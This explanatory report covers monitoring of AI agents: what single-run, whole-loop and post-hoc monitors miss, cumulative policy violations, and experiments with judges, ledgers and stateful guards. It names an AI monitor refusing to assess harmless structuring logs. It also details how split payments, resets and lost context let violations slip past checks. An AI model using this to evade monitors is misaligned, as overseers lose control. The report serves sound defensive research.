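# Monitoring AI agents over many steps: what single-run monitors miss, and how online and after-the-fact auditing compare

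## What does a monitor of an AI agent see, and when does it see it?

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task by calling tools, such as a file search, an email program or a payment system, and reading the results. A monitor is a program, a second model or a person that judges whether the agent's behaviour breaks a rule. Companies now leave agents to work unattended for hours, and the monitor does part of the job of an employee who would otherwise approve each action. Before asking how capable a monitor is, we need to know how much of the agent's history it receives and when it must give its verdict. These properties are separate, and a monitor watching live may be better or worse informed than one that reads the logs afterwards.

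### One night in an office

A small company might have an agent work through its office request queue overnight. An employee types one goal, "clear the queue", and goes home. The agent opens the first request, an expense claim. It reads the receipt, looks up the expense policy and pays the claim. Each action, together with its result, is a *step*, and the ordered record of steps from opening the claim to closing it is a *run*. Before moving on, the agent saves a note that it has paid the claim and that the claimant sends receipts as photographs. The next request starts a new run, in which the agent can read the note.

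The whole night is a *loop*, a series of runs that start from one goal and can each read what earlier runs saved. One pass of the loop is an *iteration*. *Safety Does Not Compose* (Wu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) divides an iteration into stages: the agent looks at the incoming work, admits some of it, carries out each admitted item as one run, checks the outcome, writes to memory and decides whether to continue. An iteration can therefore contain several runs, though in the office it contains one. *Loop state* is whatever is kept from one iteration to the next. The agent keeps some of it, such as its notes and the list of open requests. The monitor may also keep some, such as a running total of the money spent or a list of requests it has refused.

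A *commit* is an action that has taken effect and that nobody can undo. Sending an email and making a bank transfer are commits, but drafting an email is not, because the agent can delete the draft. Commits are the main reason timing matters. If every step were reversible, the company could read the log later and repair any damage it found.

Arrangements like this are already available. Anthropic's documentation for its coding agent, Claude Code, describes a scheduled task that reads newly opened issues every weeknight, labels them, assigns owners and posts a summary. Each night's run starts a new session. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), the self-driving company Nuro has research agents work overnight and return finished code for review by morning.

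Papers differ in what they mean by "trajectory". Wu and colleagues use it for one run inside the loop, and Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents*, likewise use it for a single sequence of tool calls. In *AgentForesight* (2026), which deals with teams of agents, a trajectory covers the whole team's workflow. In this report, "trajectory" always means one run, and "loop" means anything longer.

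### How much the monitor sees

Suppose the company has two rules for payments: any payment above 2,000 dollars needs a manager's signature, and payments can't total more than 5,000 dollars in a day. A monitor that sees one step at a time can enforce the 2,000-dollar rule but not the daily limit, because a request to pay 1,800 dollars doesn't show what the agent paid earlier. Many existing guardrails work this way. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) describes them as per-call guardrails, which test a condition on the pending tool call only.

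A *final-output supervisor* reads only the finished product, here the reply to a colleague or the summary in the morning. People often work this way too. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), a study of software developers who use agents, participants rarely watched an agent live, and some reviewed only what it produced. The study suggests this was because they mostly handed over small tasks that finished quickly. Reviewing only the output is poorly suited to a night of payments, since "all claims paid" reads the same whether or not the agent stayed under the limit. A status label alone gives even less information. Anthropic's documentation warns that "succeeded" on a scheduled run means only that the session ended without a reported failure, not that the agent completed the work.

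A monitor that sees the whole run can examine the steps that led to the output as well as the output itself. *AgentDoG 1.5* (2026), a safety framework for agents, evaluates the final reply together with the tool calls and observations that produced it. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited internal use of a long-running model revealed failures that the company's existing evaluations had missed. OpenAI paused access to the model and added "trajectory-level monitoring" before restoring some access.

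To check the daily limit, however, a monitor needs figures from the whole loop. If the agent pays 1,800, 1,900 and 1,700 dollars on three separate requests, each run is within the rules, but the night's total is 400 dollars over the limit. This is a *cumulative violation*, a breach made of parts that each pass their own check. A monitor that sees a whole loop can still miss some breaches. If agents in three departments each pay the same invoice, each loop looks normal on its own, and the duplicates appear only when someone compares the three agents' runs.

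A monitor may also see only part of each step, even if it follows every one. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier, a second model that reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls and allows or blocks the agent's actions. The designers removed the agent's prose so that the agent cannot persuade the classifier to approve an action. They also removed tool results so that hostile text on a web page cannot reach the classifier. They accept that the classifier therefore lacks some information. If the agent tries to cancel a job by its number, for example, the classifier cannot tell whether the agent looked the number up or made it up.

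### When the monitor decides

A *gate* is a monitor that must approve an action before it takes effect. Solko-Breslin and colleagues describe a gate that keeps a state $s_k$ summarizing the run so far. For a spending limit, this state can be just the total paid. When the agent proposes a tool call $t_k$, the gate holds the call and computes the state that would result, $s'_{k+1} = \Delta(s_k, t_k)$. If the policy forbids that state, the call never runs, the current state stays the same, and the agent receives feedback it can use to try something else. Otherwise the tool runs and $s'_{k+1}$ becomes the current state.

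Claude Code's auto mode is a gate in everyday use. It has been the default for new sessions on Anthropic's Pro, Max and Team plans since August 2026. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a similar gate. A separate agent approves or denies actions at the edge of the sandbox, the closed-off area where Codex may act freely (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026, *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*).

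A monitor can also follow a run without delaying it and raise an alarm when there are signs of trouble. *PrefixGuard* (2026) does this by estimating from the steps so far whether a failure is coming. Gates and live alarms are both *online monitors*, since they judge the work while it is under way and can use only what has happened so far. A *post-hoc audit* takes place after a run or a loop has ended, when the whole record is available. According to the survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), checks before execution decide whether a tool call should proceed, monitoring during execution tracks information flow and changes of state, and checks afterwards serve debugging, audit and recovery.

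In principle, a monitor can combine any amount of history with any moment of decision, though some combinations have little use. The table shows the useful ones for the office agent.

| What the monitor sees | Before an action takes effect | During the run | After the run | After the loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step | Gate compares one payment with the 2,000-dollar rule | Alarm on a single odd file deletion | – | Spot check of one log entry |
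| Final output | Reviewer reads a reply before it goes out | – | Colleague checks the finished document | Manager reads the morning summary |
| One run | Gate adds up the payments made on this request | Alarm that re-scores the run after each step | Reviewer reads the full record of one request | Auditor reads each request's record in isolation |
| Whole loop | Gate keeps the night's running total | Alarm when a refused request comes back in new words | Check of each finished request against the night's ledger | Auditor reads the whole night's record |
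| Separate runs side by side | Gate looks for the same invoice in other agents' payments | Alarm when several agents contact the same outside address | Comparison of a finished request with similar ones elsewhere | Auditor compares all departments' records |

The gate that compares one payment with the 2,000-dollar rule runs online and keeps no record of earlier payments, so it can act in time but has almost no information. The auditor reads the whole night's record, but only after the money has gone. One product can also fit several of these categories. According to Anthropic's documentation on permissions, when a Claude Code agent delegates work to a subagent, the classifier checks the assignment before the subagent starts, then each of its actions, and finally its finished work and report.

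The checking method itself need not change with the moment. Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith (2026), in *Formal Methods Meet LLMs*, define a monitor as a program that computes a function $f$ from the history so far to a verdict. A log auditor computes the verdict for every opening stretch of a log in turn:

$$f'(p_1, \ldots, p_n) = (f(p_1),\ f(p_1,p_2),\ \ldots,\ f(p_1,\ldots,p_n)).$$

Any monitor can therefore serve as an auditor by running over the log from the beginning. For the three payments above, the verdicts are "no violation yet" at 1,800 and 3,700 dollars and "violated" at 5,400, whether the program receives the payments live or from a file the next morning. *ContrAgent*, the system in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026), uses one checker per rule, both online and for offline replay.

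Turning an auditor into a monitor is harder, because an auditor can use later events to judge an earlier step and often starts out knowing that something went wrong. Finding the step that caused a known failure is a different task from deciding whether a failure occurred. *AgentForesight* describes AgentDebug-7B, a tool trained on the assumption that every record it received had ended in failure. On safe runs, it often marked a harmless early step as the cause of failure, even when given the complete record.

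### Why many monitors start afresh with each run

Even a monitor that remembers every step of a run may lose that memory when the run ends. Wu and colleagues formalise this as *per-trajectory reset*, meaning that the monitor's safety state starts every run at the same value $\theta_0$, whatever happened in earlier runs. In the defence they study, that state includes a record of recent violations, the minimum level of checking, the permissions in force and the saved restore points. A *single-run monitor* is one with this property.

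Designers have good reasons for the reset. Wu and colleagues say it makes a defence "stateless and analyzable". Each verdict depends on only one run, so an engineer can test the monitor on separate tasks and replay a disputed case without reconstructing earlier runs. A reset also keeps a false alarm in one run from hampering legitimate work in the next. Most agent-safety benchmarks fit this design because they also treat one task at a time. *One Monitor Does Not Fit All* (2026) includes a small demonstration with an incident-response agent, in which each of four scenarios begins with a fresh monitor state.

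The agent's memory often doesn't reset when the monitor's does. Claude Code counts the actions that its classifier blocks and falls back to asking the user after three in a row or twenty in total. Anthropic's documentation says the total lasts for the session. A scheduled task on a user's own computer starts a fresh session each time, but Anthropic's guide to those tasks says that by default it works in the folder as it stands, including unfinished changes. So a nightly task in auto mode would start with the count of blocked actions at zero and the previous night's files still in place.

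Wu and colleagues study a single-run monitor that keeps no record of its own after a reset but can still read any history in its current input, such as notes the agent has recalled from memory. They prove that, under certain conditions on what it can observe, such a monitor flags an attack spread over several runs no more often than it flags innocent work.

A monitor can also lose an instruction in the middle of a run. If a user tells Claude Code "don't push", the classifier rereads the conversation at each check to find that instruction, rather than storing it as a rule. The instruction can therefore disappear when the software condenses a long conversation to save space. Anthropic advises users who need a firm guarantee to write a separate deny rule.

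### Hits, false alarms and delay

Suppose the office agent works 100 nights and breaks a rule on 10 of them. The monitor raises an alarm on 8 of those 10 nights, so its *true-positive rate* is 80%. It also raises an alarm on 9 of the other 90 nights, so its *false-positive rate* is 10%. More than half of the company's 17 alarms are false, even though both rates seem good. Neither rate means much alone, since a monitor that flags every night has a true-positive rate of 100%.

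In a published experiment that Anthropic commissioned, 1,053 paid testers each saw one clearly dangerous command among ordinary permission prompts. Of these testers, 13.6% stopped the command, while the auto mode classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Both figures are true-positive rates, and the experiment did not include the matching false-positive rates. However, ordinary Claude Code users reject only about 3% of permission prompts, so people rarely block harmless work.

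A stricter monitor usually catches more violations but also raises more false alarms. Claude Code's classifier has a fast first stage that errs towards blocking and a slower second stage that reconsiders what the first one flagged. In Anthropic's own tests, the fast stage alone blocked 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of real cases in which an agent had overstepped its instructions. With both stages, the false-positive rate fell to 0.4% and the share of missed cases rose to 17%, a rough figure because the test set held only 52 such cases. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) sets the alarm threshold to keep missed detections below a chosen level and accepts the resulting false alarms.

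The 0.4% false-block rate is per action, so over a night with 200 reviewed actions, the chance of at least one false block would be about 55% if the errors were independent.

*Detection delay* is the number of steps between the breach and the alarm. Suppose that on one of the bad nights the payment that breaks the daily limit goes out at step 40 and the alarm comes at step 46. The delay is six steps, and if the agent made another payment at step 43, the alarm was correct but came too late to stop either payment. An audit after step 300 would find the same breach with a delay of 260 steps, while a gate that refused the payment at step 40 would have prevented it. A breach that a monitor never finds has no delay to include in an average, so Wu and colleagues cut off the time to detection at the length of the loop. When a warning comes before a failure, the useful measure is its lead, or how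 far ahead of the failure it comes. *PrefixGuard* reports a trade-off between how early its warnings come and how many failures they catch.

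## How can every step pass its check while the whole run breaks the rule?

The office agent broke its daily limit with three payments in three separate runs. An agent can also break a rule this way within a single run, even with no attacker and no faulty component. Kurady, Grandhi and colleagues (2026) name this pattern in *Compositional Policy Violations* and define it by three conditions: each step is checked only on its own, each step does its job correctly under that check, and the sequence as a whole breaks a rule about the whole sequence. In the terms used so far, this is a cumulative violation within one run.

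Most of their examples come from insurance underwriting, which means deciding whether to insure a customer and on what terms. Several software components, some of them agents, handle each application in turn. Here, a step is one component's work on an application, and a run is the whole process from submission to decision.

Improving the check on each step would not help, even with a more capable model. A request to buy $90 of paper looks the same whether it is the day's first purchase or the one that breaks a daily limit, so a check that receives only the request must either block the harmless purchase or allow the violation. The gate that Solko-Breslin and colleagues describe avoids this because it keeps a running total.

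Other papers from the same year make the same distinction. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) defines a policy as a function of the agent's identity, the path so far, the proposed next action and the state of the organisation, and treats ordinary access control as the special case that ignores the path. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) separates local violations, such as a transfer to a banned recipient, from those that are visible only in relation to earlier events. Kurady and colleagues say that monitoring whole runs is not new, but they add a classification of these violations into four types, each of which needs a different repair.

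### A limit checked too early

An insurer requires any account with more than $250,000 of losses in the past five years to go to an underwriting manager before anyone quotes a price. The first document shows losses of $210,000, so an automated check finds the account below the limit and sends the application for an automatic quote. A later document adds a closed claim for $75,000, correctly dated within the five years. Losses now total $285,000, but nothing repeats the check, and the customer gets an automatic quote.

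Kurady and colleagues call this *threshold laundering*, although nobody in the example is trying to hide anything. No single step has both the final total and the rule. The gate applies the rule when the total is 210,000 dollars, and the step that reads the new claim in the later document has no rule about referrals. The fix is to apply the existing rule again to the committed value, the one the company acts on, which takes one recalculation and one comparison.

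An engineer might reasonably call this a design bug. Kurady and colleagues try to distinguish a missing recalculation, which they call an "omitted design element", from a compositional violation, which happens in a correctly designed workflow. But the repair they prescribe here is a recalculation that the design left out, so the distinction is weak. It makes little difference to monitoring, because the checks on individual steps pass either way.

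### A total that nobody keeps

A purchasing agent may not spend more than 100 dollars on one item without approval, or more than 250 dollars in a day. It makes three purchases of 90 dollars each. Each purchase passes the first rule, but together they come to 270 dollars and break the second. This is a *cumulative sum violation*, in which no gate checks the daily total. In the insurer's case, a gate for losses existed but ran too early. Lowering the limit per purchase would not solve the problem, because with a limit of 50 dollars the agent could still break the daily limit with six purchases.

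None of the existing checks computes the sum, so the fix is to add one that keeps a running total. The total can combine different kinds of quantities. In a loan application, the income check, the amount requested and the debt-to-income ratio can each be acceptable while the combined risk score is above the referral threshold, and no component computes that score.

Protocols differ in whether they track total spending. *AIP* (2026), a protocol for passing permissions from one agent to another, lets an agent delegate a task with a budget of, for example, 50 cents. That budget limits only a single grant of permission. The protocol records actual costs for later audit but leaves any limit on total spending to the software that runs the agents. A company that relied on these budgets to cap its total spending could overspend even if every delegated task stayed within its budget. *AESP* (2026),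 a payment protocol for agents, keeps daily, weekly and monthly totals that include money reserved but not yet paid. It checks the limit and reserves the amount in one operation, so two simultaneous requests cannot both spend the same remaining budget.

Peng and Wu (2026), in *Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems*, show why the reservation matters. Suppose a team has spent 9 of its 10 credits and two of its agents each request a one-credit transfer. If both checks run before either transfer is counted, both transfers go through and the team has spent 11. A manager's approval can go out of date in the same way if other payments use up the budget while the manager is deciding. In a scripted test without a language model, 256 transfers competed for a budget with room for 50. Checks made only at the time of the request let about 80 through, while systems that protected the total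 until the payment took effect allowed exactly 50. Kurady and colleagues exclude such timing faults from their definition, but anyone who adds a running total for several agents will have to handle them.

Banks face an older version of this problem. They must report cash transactions above 10,000 dollars to the US government, so some customers split a large sum into smaller ones. Congress banned this practice, known as *structuring*, in 1986. In the U.S. Supreme Court case *Ratzlaf et ux. v. United States* (1994), a gambler who owed a casino 160,000 dollars brought 100,000 dollars in cash, learned of the reporting rule, and then bought cashier's checks from different banks, each for less than 10,000 dollars, so that no single purchase was large enough to report.

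Regulators also use a running total. Under the current rule, eCFR's *§ 1010.313 Aggregation*, several cash transactions count as one if the bank knows that they are by or for the same person and they total more than 10,000 dollars in one business day. FinCEN's *Currency Transaction Reporting*, a ruling by the US Treasury's financial crimes bureau, deals with a customer who gives 7,000 dollars to each of two agents of a money-transfer company on the same day. The company must file the report because it knows about both transactions, even though neither agent knows about the other's.

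FinCEN's *Suspicious Activity Reporting (Structuring)* points out that a daily total misses deposits of 9,900 dollars made on different days, even when the customer is deliberately avoiding a report. Structuring differs from the agent case because it requires intent to evade the report, whereas the purchasing agent breaks its 250-dollar limit whatever its purpose. FFIEC's *Appendix G*, part of the manual for US bank examiners, warns against assuming that intent from two such deposits on a Monday and a Wednesday.

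### Judgement calls that add up

The insurer in the third example must escalate any account with three or more material exceptions, meaning departures from its guidelines serious enough to matter. One component reads the submission and flags four possible exceptions: an expired certificate, a conflict over the address of two locations, an unclassified earlier loss, and a discrepancy in floor area. The next component decides that the two locations are the same property, which leaves three. Another matches the loss to a claim already on file, which leaves two. A third finds the floor-area discrepancy small enough to ignore, which leaves one. The router, which decides who reviews the account, counts one exception and does not escalate the account.

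None of these components had the authority to decide who reviews the account, but together they decided it. Kurady and colleagues call this *authority creep*. The router has a count of one, and no step has a record linking that count to the four original flags. The fix is to trace the decision back to the original evidence, so that the router counts exceptions from that evidence using the policy's own definition.

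A case qualifies only if no single removal is enough to change the outcome. Three exceptions instead of four still lead to escalation, so any of the three components acting alone would have been harmless. This makes it hard to blame one step. If merging records takes the count from four to three and reclassifying takes it to two, reclassifying seems to be at fault. If the same components do the same work in the reverse order, merging seems to be at fault.

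This example may not break the rule, though. Kurady and colleagues count only judgement calls towards authority creep, not corrections of errors that have one right answer. Merging one property listed twice and removing a duplicate loss both look like corrections. If they are, only two real exceptions remain even if the floor-area discrepancy is material, and the router was right not to escalate. The case is a violation only if at least two of the three removals were open to dispute. Recounting the original flags is therefore not enough, because someone still has to decide which removals were legitimate.

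### Summaries that lose the qualifiers

In the last type, *context collapse*, a person with the proper authority does review the case. The submission contains five facts that together support a referral: an unclear business classification, an unverified sprinkler certificate, a large earlier loss still under investigation, a gap in previous insurance, and a note about pending litigation. The first summary leaves out the certificate because outside data now covers fire protection. The second leaves out the insurance gap and the litigation because neither affects the price formula. It keeps the loss as $180,000 but drops the words "under investigation". The last summary keeps only the unclear classification, and the underwriter who reads it approves the account.

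Each summary's checker can compare it only with the version before it, so no step compares the final file with the original submission. Kurady and colleagues illustrate this with a score for how far each summary drifts from its input. The three drifts are 0.06, 0.08 and 0.07, each within the tolerance, but the final file is 0.19 away from the original, enough to change the decision. Reading the final file more carefully would not help the underwriter, because the missing facts are not in it. The fix is to keep the original documents and work out the decision from them again before committing.

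*When Summaries Distort Decisions* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) supports part of this account. Language models summarised 300 sections of quarterly reports from large US companies, and two other models judged whether each original and each summary was good, neutral or bad news for the share price. The share of facts that supplied context, such as caveats and comparisons, fell from 25% in the originals to 9% in the summaries. The judgement changed for 31.5% of the reports when the models read the summary instead of the original, compared with 7.0% when they read the original again.

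To test whether missing context was responsible, Lee and colleagues added omitted facts back to summaries that had changed the judgement. Adding the missing context restored the original judgement in 37% of cases, compared with 16–19% for the same number of routine or random facts. Missing context seems to explain much, but not all, of the effect. Even when the summary limit rose from 5 bullet points to 40, the rate of changed judgements stayed well above the rereading rate.

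When Lee and colleagues asked the summariser to keep caveats and comparisons, the rate fell from 31.5% to 21.2%, still three times the rate for rereading. Their experiments covered a single round of summarising, in finance, with models as the readers. Losses could plausibly build up over several faithful hand-offs until a human reviewer makes a mistake, but the experiments did not test this.

An agent that summarises its own history to save space can lose rules as well as facts. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026), summaries by GPT models dropped most of the task's rules almost every time. It's less clear that this leads to violations. The study compared later rule-breaking when the summary had dropped a rule and when it had kept the rule, and the difference could easily have been chance (p = 0.33).

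### Would it be enough to run the gate last?

Kurady and colleagues accept that a check at the very end works for a single quantity, such as the insurer's losses in the first example. But they argue that this is already a check on the whole run, because it needs the total from earlier steps and applies a rule that belongs to another step. They also argue that no single position is late enough for several quantities, which may become final at different points: losses after the documents arrive, the premium after pricing, and the amount at risk after changes to the policy's terms.

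The first reply is right, but anyone who makes it accepts most of the objection. The second is weaker than it sounds, because in a workflow with one commitment at the end, a check just before that commitment comes late enough to cover everything. Kurady and colleagues place their own repeat check there. Their point holds when a run commits more than once. For example, if the insurer sends a binding quote before the later steps finish, a gate at the end of the run can't take it back.

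The other three types give a better reason to doubt that running the gate last is enough. The router that failed to escalate already ran after all the removals, but it read a count that earlier steps had reduced. The underwriter also came last, but read a file with most of the relevant facts missing. The purchasing agent had no daily spending gate to move. Running the gate last fixes only one of the four types. In the others, the gate needs information that its position alone does not provide.

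### What a recount from the raw records depends on

Kurady and colleagues propose a detector that would cover all four types. It records every prompt, tool call, approval, memory write and hand-off in order, and rebuilds the state of the case from that record. It then looks for runs that pass the rules for single steps but fail the rules for the whole run. When a rule concerns the whole run, the detector must judge the run from the full record, not a shortened one. It must also recompute every quantity from the raw records instead of using the pipeline's own figures. For example, the purchasing agent's total would come from the payment records, not the agent's note of what it had spent.

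Nobody has yet tested this design, and the worked cases are invented. In the table for the summarising example, the business classification is even missing from one summary but present in the next, which was made from it. The cases show that such violations are possible, but they don't show how common they are. Evidence that monitors catch more when they track totals comes from other experiments, which measure this within single runs.

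The detector can recompute only from the data the pipeline has kept. If a component deletes an exception instead of marking it as resolved, nobody can later tell that there were four exceptions. Kurady and colleagues consider such a violation undetectable, whatever software the company adds downstream. A monitor can at least avoid treating missing records as evidence that the run followed the rule. The gate in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* returns "allowed", "violation" or "unknown", and it uses "unknown" when the record behind a proposed action is incomplete.

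A monitor with a complete record can still compute a wrong total. If one supplier appears under three names, the monitor may keep three totals, none of them over the limit. The bank rule has a similar weakness, since it applies only when the bank knows that the transactions belong together. The monitor can also count the same loss twice if it appears under two claim numbers. When the purchases are spread over several agents, the full record of any one run may contain nothing wrong.

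Rules that call for judgement are even harder to check than payment totals, because deciding whether an exception is "material" means interpreting a standard written in prose. If a language model made the original decision and a similar model repeats it during the recount, both may make the same mistake, and the detector will find no discrepancy. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured how often this happens when models judge which of two answers is better. Three leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were right 91–93% of the time, but they made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent.

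Using another company's model therefore gives little protection. In the same experiments, errors were about as strongly correlated between leading models from different companies (0.42) as between models from the same company (0.40). Pairing a leading model with a smaller open-weight one lowered the correlation to 0.07, but the smaller models were right only about two-thirds of the time. The exact figures may not carry over to classifying insurance exceptions, because the models in these experiments were choosing between two answers. Kurady and colleagues ask for an interpreter independent of the pipeline and tied to the text of the policy, not to patterns learned from past decisions.

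The repairs also differ greatly in how much work they take. A running total needs one stored number for each limit and each party. Context collapse requires working out the decision again from the original documents, which takes nearly as much work as making it without automation. A company that automated its underwriting to save that work would probably do this only for its largest or least reversible decisions.

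## Within one run, is it enough to show the monitor the earlier steps?

Showing the monitor the earlier steps is usually not enough, at least with the models that researchers have tested as judges. Reading the log can give a monitor the evidence it needs to catch a violation that depends on the whole run. The purchasing agent's log, for instance, contains all three 90-dollar orders, which are enough to show that the agent has passed its daily limit. But in experiments, judges that saw more of a run caught few extra violations, and in long logs they could hardly tell harmful runs from harmless ones.

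The other remedy is to keep an explicit record during the run, such as the total spent so far, the source of each file's contents, or the permissions the user has given. The monitor then only has to compare the record with the rule, whereas a judge with the raw log must find the relevant steps and combine them again at every check. Monitors that keep a record did much better in tests, but the tests were small and mostly synthetic, and several gave these monitors advantages unrelated to memory.

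### Adding a few earlier steps

*SAFETYDRIFT* (Dhodapkar and Pishori, 2026) compared monitors on runs in which Claude Sonnet did office and programming tasks in a simulated environment. In a typical violation, the agent reads a confidential file, writes a summary and emails it outside the company. Claude Haiku, a smaller model, judged every step of the 72 runs kept for testing, 38 of which contained a violation. When Haiku was given only the current step, it caught 52.6% of the violating runs and raised false alarms on 38.2% of the safe ones. When it was given the three most recent actions, those figures rose to 57.9% and 47.1%.

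In number of runs, that is two more violations caught and three more false alarms, which could easily be chance. Dhodapkar and Pishori conclude that context made the judge raise more alarms without making it better at telling violations from acceptable runs, but 72 runs are too few to establish this. The result is still evidence against the idea that a little more history would fix the judge. Three steps may also have been too few, since the average run had about eight and the agent could have read the confidential file near the start.

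In *StepShield*, Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test with longer histories. They used language models to write 1,278 coding runs of 3 to 20 steps, half of them with a violation such as sending out secret data, and had GPT-4.1-mini judge each step. It caught 58% of the violations when shown only the current step, 60% with three earlier steps, 62% with five and 60% with all earlier steps.

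This flat result is weaker evidence about cumulative violations than it seems. To check a spending limit, a judge needs to see earlier purchases, but each violation in this set begins at one marked step, so the judge rarely needs the history. The catch rate also depended far more on the test set than on the amount of context. With five earlier steps, the same judge caught 95% of the violations in a separate set of 216 runs.

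### Reading a long log

A monitor that reads every step faces a different problem when the relevant steps are far apart. In *Paranoid Monitors*, Yang, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) used records of an agent that reads a user's email to find out what she owes her friends and then pays them. They padded these records with irrelevant searches until the longest exceeded 50,000 tokens (roughly 37,000 words). Each record with a violation had a harmless counterpart. Seven Claude models, from the 3.5, 4 and 4.5 generations, gave every record a suspicion score from 1 to 5.

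Yang and colleagues measured the judges by the *suspicion gap*, the average score of the violating records minus the average score of the harmless ones:

$$\Delta = \mu_{\text{violating}} - \mu_{\text{harmless}}.$$

For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the gap shrank to almost zero in records longer than 50,000 tokens. In records longer than 30,000 tokens, judges sometimes scored the harmless twins higher than the violating ones.

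The tested remedy splits the work between two models. The first reads the full log and writes a *ledger*, a short list of relevant facts such as each payment and its recipient. The second scores the ledger without seeing the log. With this split, the gap in the longest records rose above 1.5 for most kinds of violation. The weakest model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, gained little on the harder kinds.

One kind was structuring, in which three transfers of $3,100 replaced a forbidden transfer of $9,500. When Claude Haiku 4.5 read the log directly, it refused to assess any such record of up to 40,000 tokens, apparently because it mistook the task for a request to help with money laundering. The ledger avoided these refusals by listing the payments in neutral terms, but the second model sometimes did not flag them as a result.

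The comparison probably makes the ledger look more useful than it is. The judge that read the full log was told to look for suspicious behaviour in general, and that actions without explicit authorisation are not suspicious. The model that wrote the ledger had a specific question for each kind of violation, such as whether a payment respected the user's restriction. For three of the four kinds, it was also told to write "pass" or "fail" in the ledger. Some of the improvement therefore probably comes from knowing what to look for. The test also used only variations of one bank-transfer task.

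*Write Once, Check Many* (Nagarajan, Panesar and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by an overlapping team, removes this advantage because the model that writes the ledger never sees the rule. On rules that combine several facts, a model separated violating from innocent runs better when it read the ledger (0.777, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect) than when it read the log (0.706). But on a second set of runs, where the rules required counting orders or adding up amounts, a larger model reading the log did better than the smaller one reading the ledger. The ledger was a prose account that listed the payments without a total, so the smaller model still had to add them up.

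A monitor can also fail to use a relevant fact it has been given. *The Oversight Gap* (Xu, 2026) describes an experiment in which an assistant tells a customer a piece of personal data, such as a delivery address, and the monitor must decide whether the data belongs to someone else. When monitors also received the correct value from the database, their accuracy was only 68.2%, compared with 50% for guessing. When Xu added an explicit rule for comparing the two values, all six models were right every time. These monitors had only one fact to use, whereas a monitor with a long log must also work out which steps contain the facts it needs.

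All of these judges are older than the best models of late 2026, which may well read long logs better. But even a better judge would have to reread all 300 steps at every check to find the payments, while adding each payment to a stored total as it arrives takes one operation.

### Keeping totals, origins and permissions

The simplest record is a running total. *Local Allow, Global Deny* (Pandey, Jain and colleagues, 2026) tested one on a live agent that manages a calendar. The user consents to the agent disclosing only a limited amount of information in total, and no single disclosure breaks the limit. Qwen3-30B, an open-weight model, did the task 60 times under each of three arrangements. With no guard, it broke the limit in 22 runs. With a guard that checked whether each action fitted the declared purpose, it broke the limit in 20, a difference well within chance. With a guard that tracked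 the total disclosed, it never broke the limit, and this guard blocked none of the 120 legitimate control runs.

The count of zero violations is almost true by definition, because the guard blocks any action that would take the total past the limit, and passing the limit is the violation. Pandey and colleagues treat it as a check that the guard works as designed. The comparison between 22 and 20 is more informative, because the purpose guard was a real safeguard and made no measurable difference. But neither guard read the full log, so the experiment shows that a monitor needs the history, not that storing a total is better than rereading the log.

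Agents also differ greatly in how often they break such a limit. A second open-weight model, Gemma-4, never broke it in 180 runs. In all ten runs of a separate test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 stayed within the narrow period that the user had agreed to share.

Totals don't help when a rule concerns where information came from. Suppose a user asks an agent to send an auditor "summary totals only". The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv, and several steps later it asks to send the file. The auditor is an approved recipient and the file name is unremarkable, so the monitor needs a record of what went into the file to detect the problem.

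The monitor in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* does this by tracking *lineage*. Every file has a set of ancestors, and when the agent writes a new file $z'$ after reading inputs $z_1, \ldots, z_k$, the new file inherits all of their ancestors:

$$\mathcal{L}(z') \supseteq \mathcal{L}(z_1) \cup \cdots \cup \mathcal{L}(z_k).$$

The rule is deliberately cautious, since the agent may have read an input without using it. Knowing a file's sources isn't enough to decide the invoice case, because a proper summary is also made from the raw rows. The monitor therefore also checks how the agent made the file. It gets both kinds of information from a recorder of the actual tool calls, never from the agent's own description of its work.

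The researchers removed parts of the record one at a time to find out which ones mattered. They tested each version of the monitor on 80 moments when the agent was about to complete a cumulative violation, and counted false alerts on 120 other cases.

| What the monitor had | Cumulative violations caught (of 80) | False alerts (of 120) |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 69 | 5 |
| No links between data and its source | 48 | 6 |
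| No cumulative state | 16 | 3 |
| No comparison with the user's policy | 30 | 15 |
| Only part of the event record | 51 | 8 |

The *cumulative state* is the information about files, recipients and permissions that the monitor carries from step to step. Without it, the share of violations caught fell from 86% to 20%. Removing only the links between data and its source reduced the share to 60%. When the monitor kept the cumulative state but no longer had the user's restriction, it caught fewer than half as many violations and raised three times as many false alerts. This fits Xu's finding that a fact is of limited use without a rule for applying it.

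The 80 cases are five scripted versions of each of 16 templates, so they are less varied than 80 independent cases would be. Without source links, the monitor lost 21 detections, which could come from as few as five templates, so the size of that effect is uncertain. Without cumulative state, it lost 53, which must come from at least 11 templates and are therefore harder to attribute to a few odd cases. The experiment also shows only that this monitor depends on its state, because it did not compare the monitor with a language model that read the complete event log.

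A third kind of record keeps track of permissions. In *MobileGrail*, Zhang, Li and Chen (2026) built a monitor that is small enough to run on a phone and can see at most three earlier steps there. In one example, the user asks the agent to send money, and the agent finds the recipient's number in a chat at step 2. It selects a different recipient at step 6 and is about to confirm the payment at step 9. By then the chat is too far back for the monitor to see, and nothing on the current screen identifies the right recipient.

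The monitor therefore carries a short record from step to step with separate places for three things:

- What the user has authorised, including details that the user left open and the agent looked up, such as the number in the chat.
- What the user has not authorised, such as instructions in an advertisement on the screen, or the choice of a recipient who doesn't match the number.
- Which operations the agent has completed, so that it can't make a payment twice when the user authorised it once.

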